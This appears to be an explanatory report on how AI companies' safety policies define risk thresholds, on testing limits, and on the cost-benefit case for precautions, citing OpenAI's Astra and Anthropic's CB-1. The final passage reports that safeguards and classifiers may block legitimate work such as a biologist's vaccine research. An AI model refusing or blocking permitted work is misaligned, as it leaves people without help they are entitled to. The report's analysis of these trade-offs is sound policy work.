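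The policies are especially weak on the steps between capability and harm. Stelling and colleagues think a company should describe how a risk leads to harm, state how much risk it will accept, and use both to justify its thresholds. The median score for identifying risks, which includes describing how they lead to harm, was 16%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A reader can therefore learn which ability worries a company, but often not why the company set its thresholds where it did or whether its safeguards would reduce the risk enough.

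Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks nobody has thought of yet, and had few concrete measures against losing control of their systems. Several measured risk relative to their competitors. If each company accepts whatever its rivals accept, they can all lower their standards without breaking a promise.

The scores reflect what the policies contain, not what the companies do, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. Most of the criteria come from a framework that one of the paper's authors helped develop, and other experts might weight them differently. The assessment also predates Anthropic's new policy of February 2026. But vague wording is now also a legal problem, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

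### Acting on what tests cannot rule out

Suppose a model fails a task in all 30 attempts. Its true success rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, since a model with that rate would fail all 30 attempts about 5% of the time. The tester therefore has not ruled out an ability that the model has never shown.

Precaution can still be reasonable because the possible loss is much larger than the cost of preventing it. If extra security costs $100 million and would prevent a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage, it is worth paying for as long as the chance of the attack is above 0.1%. If the security would work only half the time, the chance must be above 0.2%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% should both support the measure, even though the first expects no attack. A company's decision to pay for security is therefore not evidence that it expects an attack.

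The same reasoning could justify almost anything if people imagined a large enough disaster, so a company also needs some positive reason for suspicion. OpenAI had one on 7 August, when Astra's early results were much better than previous models' results. Its first precautions were mostly easy to reverse, and it kept testing. Less than four weeks later, it had enough evidence to replace "cannot rule out" with a definite finding about Astra's ability. Anthropic's doubt about CB-1 has lasted through several models. More exam questions alone are unlikely to resolve it, because the missing evidence is about what beginners can do in a laboratory.

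Precautions can obstruct legitimate work as well as cost money. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic's classifiers might block a request from a biologist working on a vaccine. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes one way to reduce this problem, a verification programme that organisations can apply to if the safeguards impede their biological research. Anthropic can then relax the limits for people it has checked, without having to know how likely everyone else is to misuse the model.
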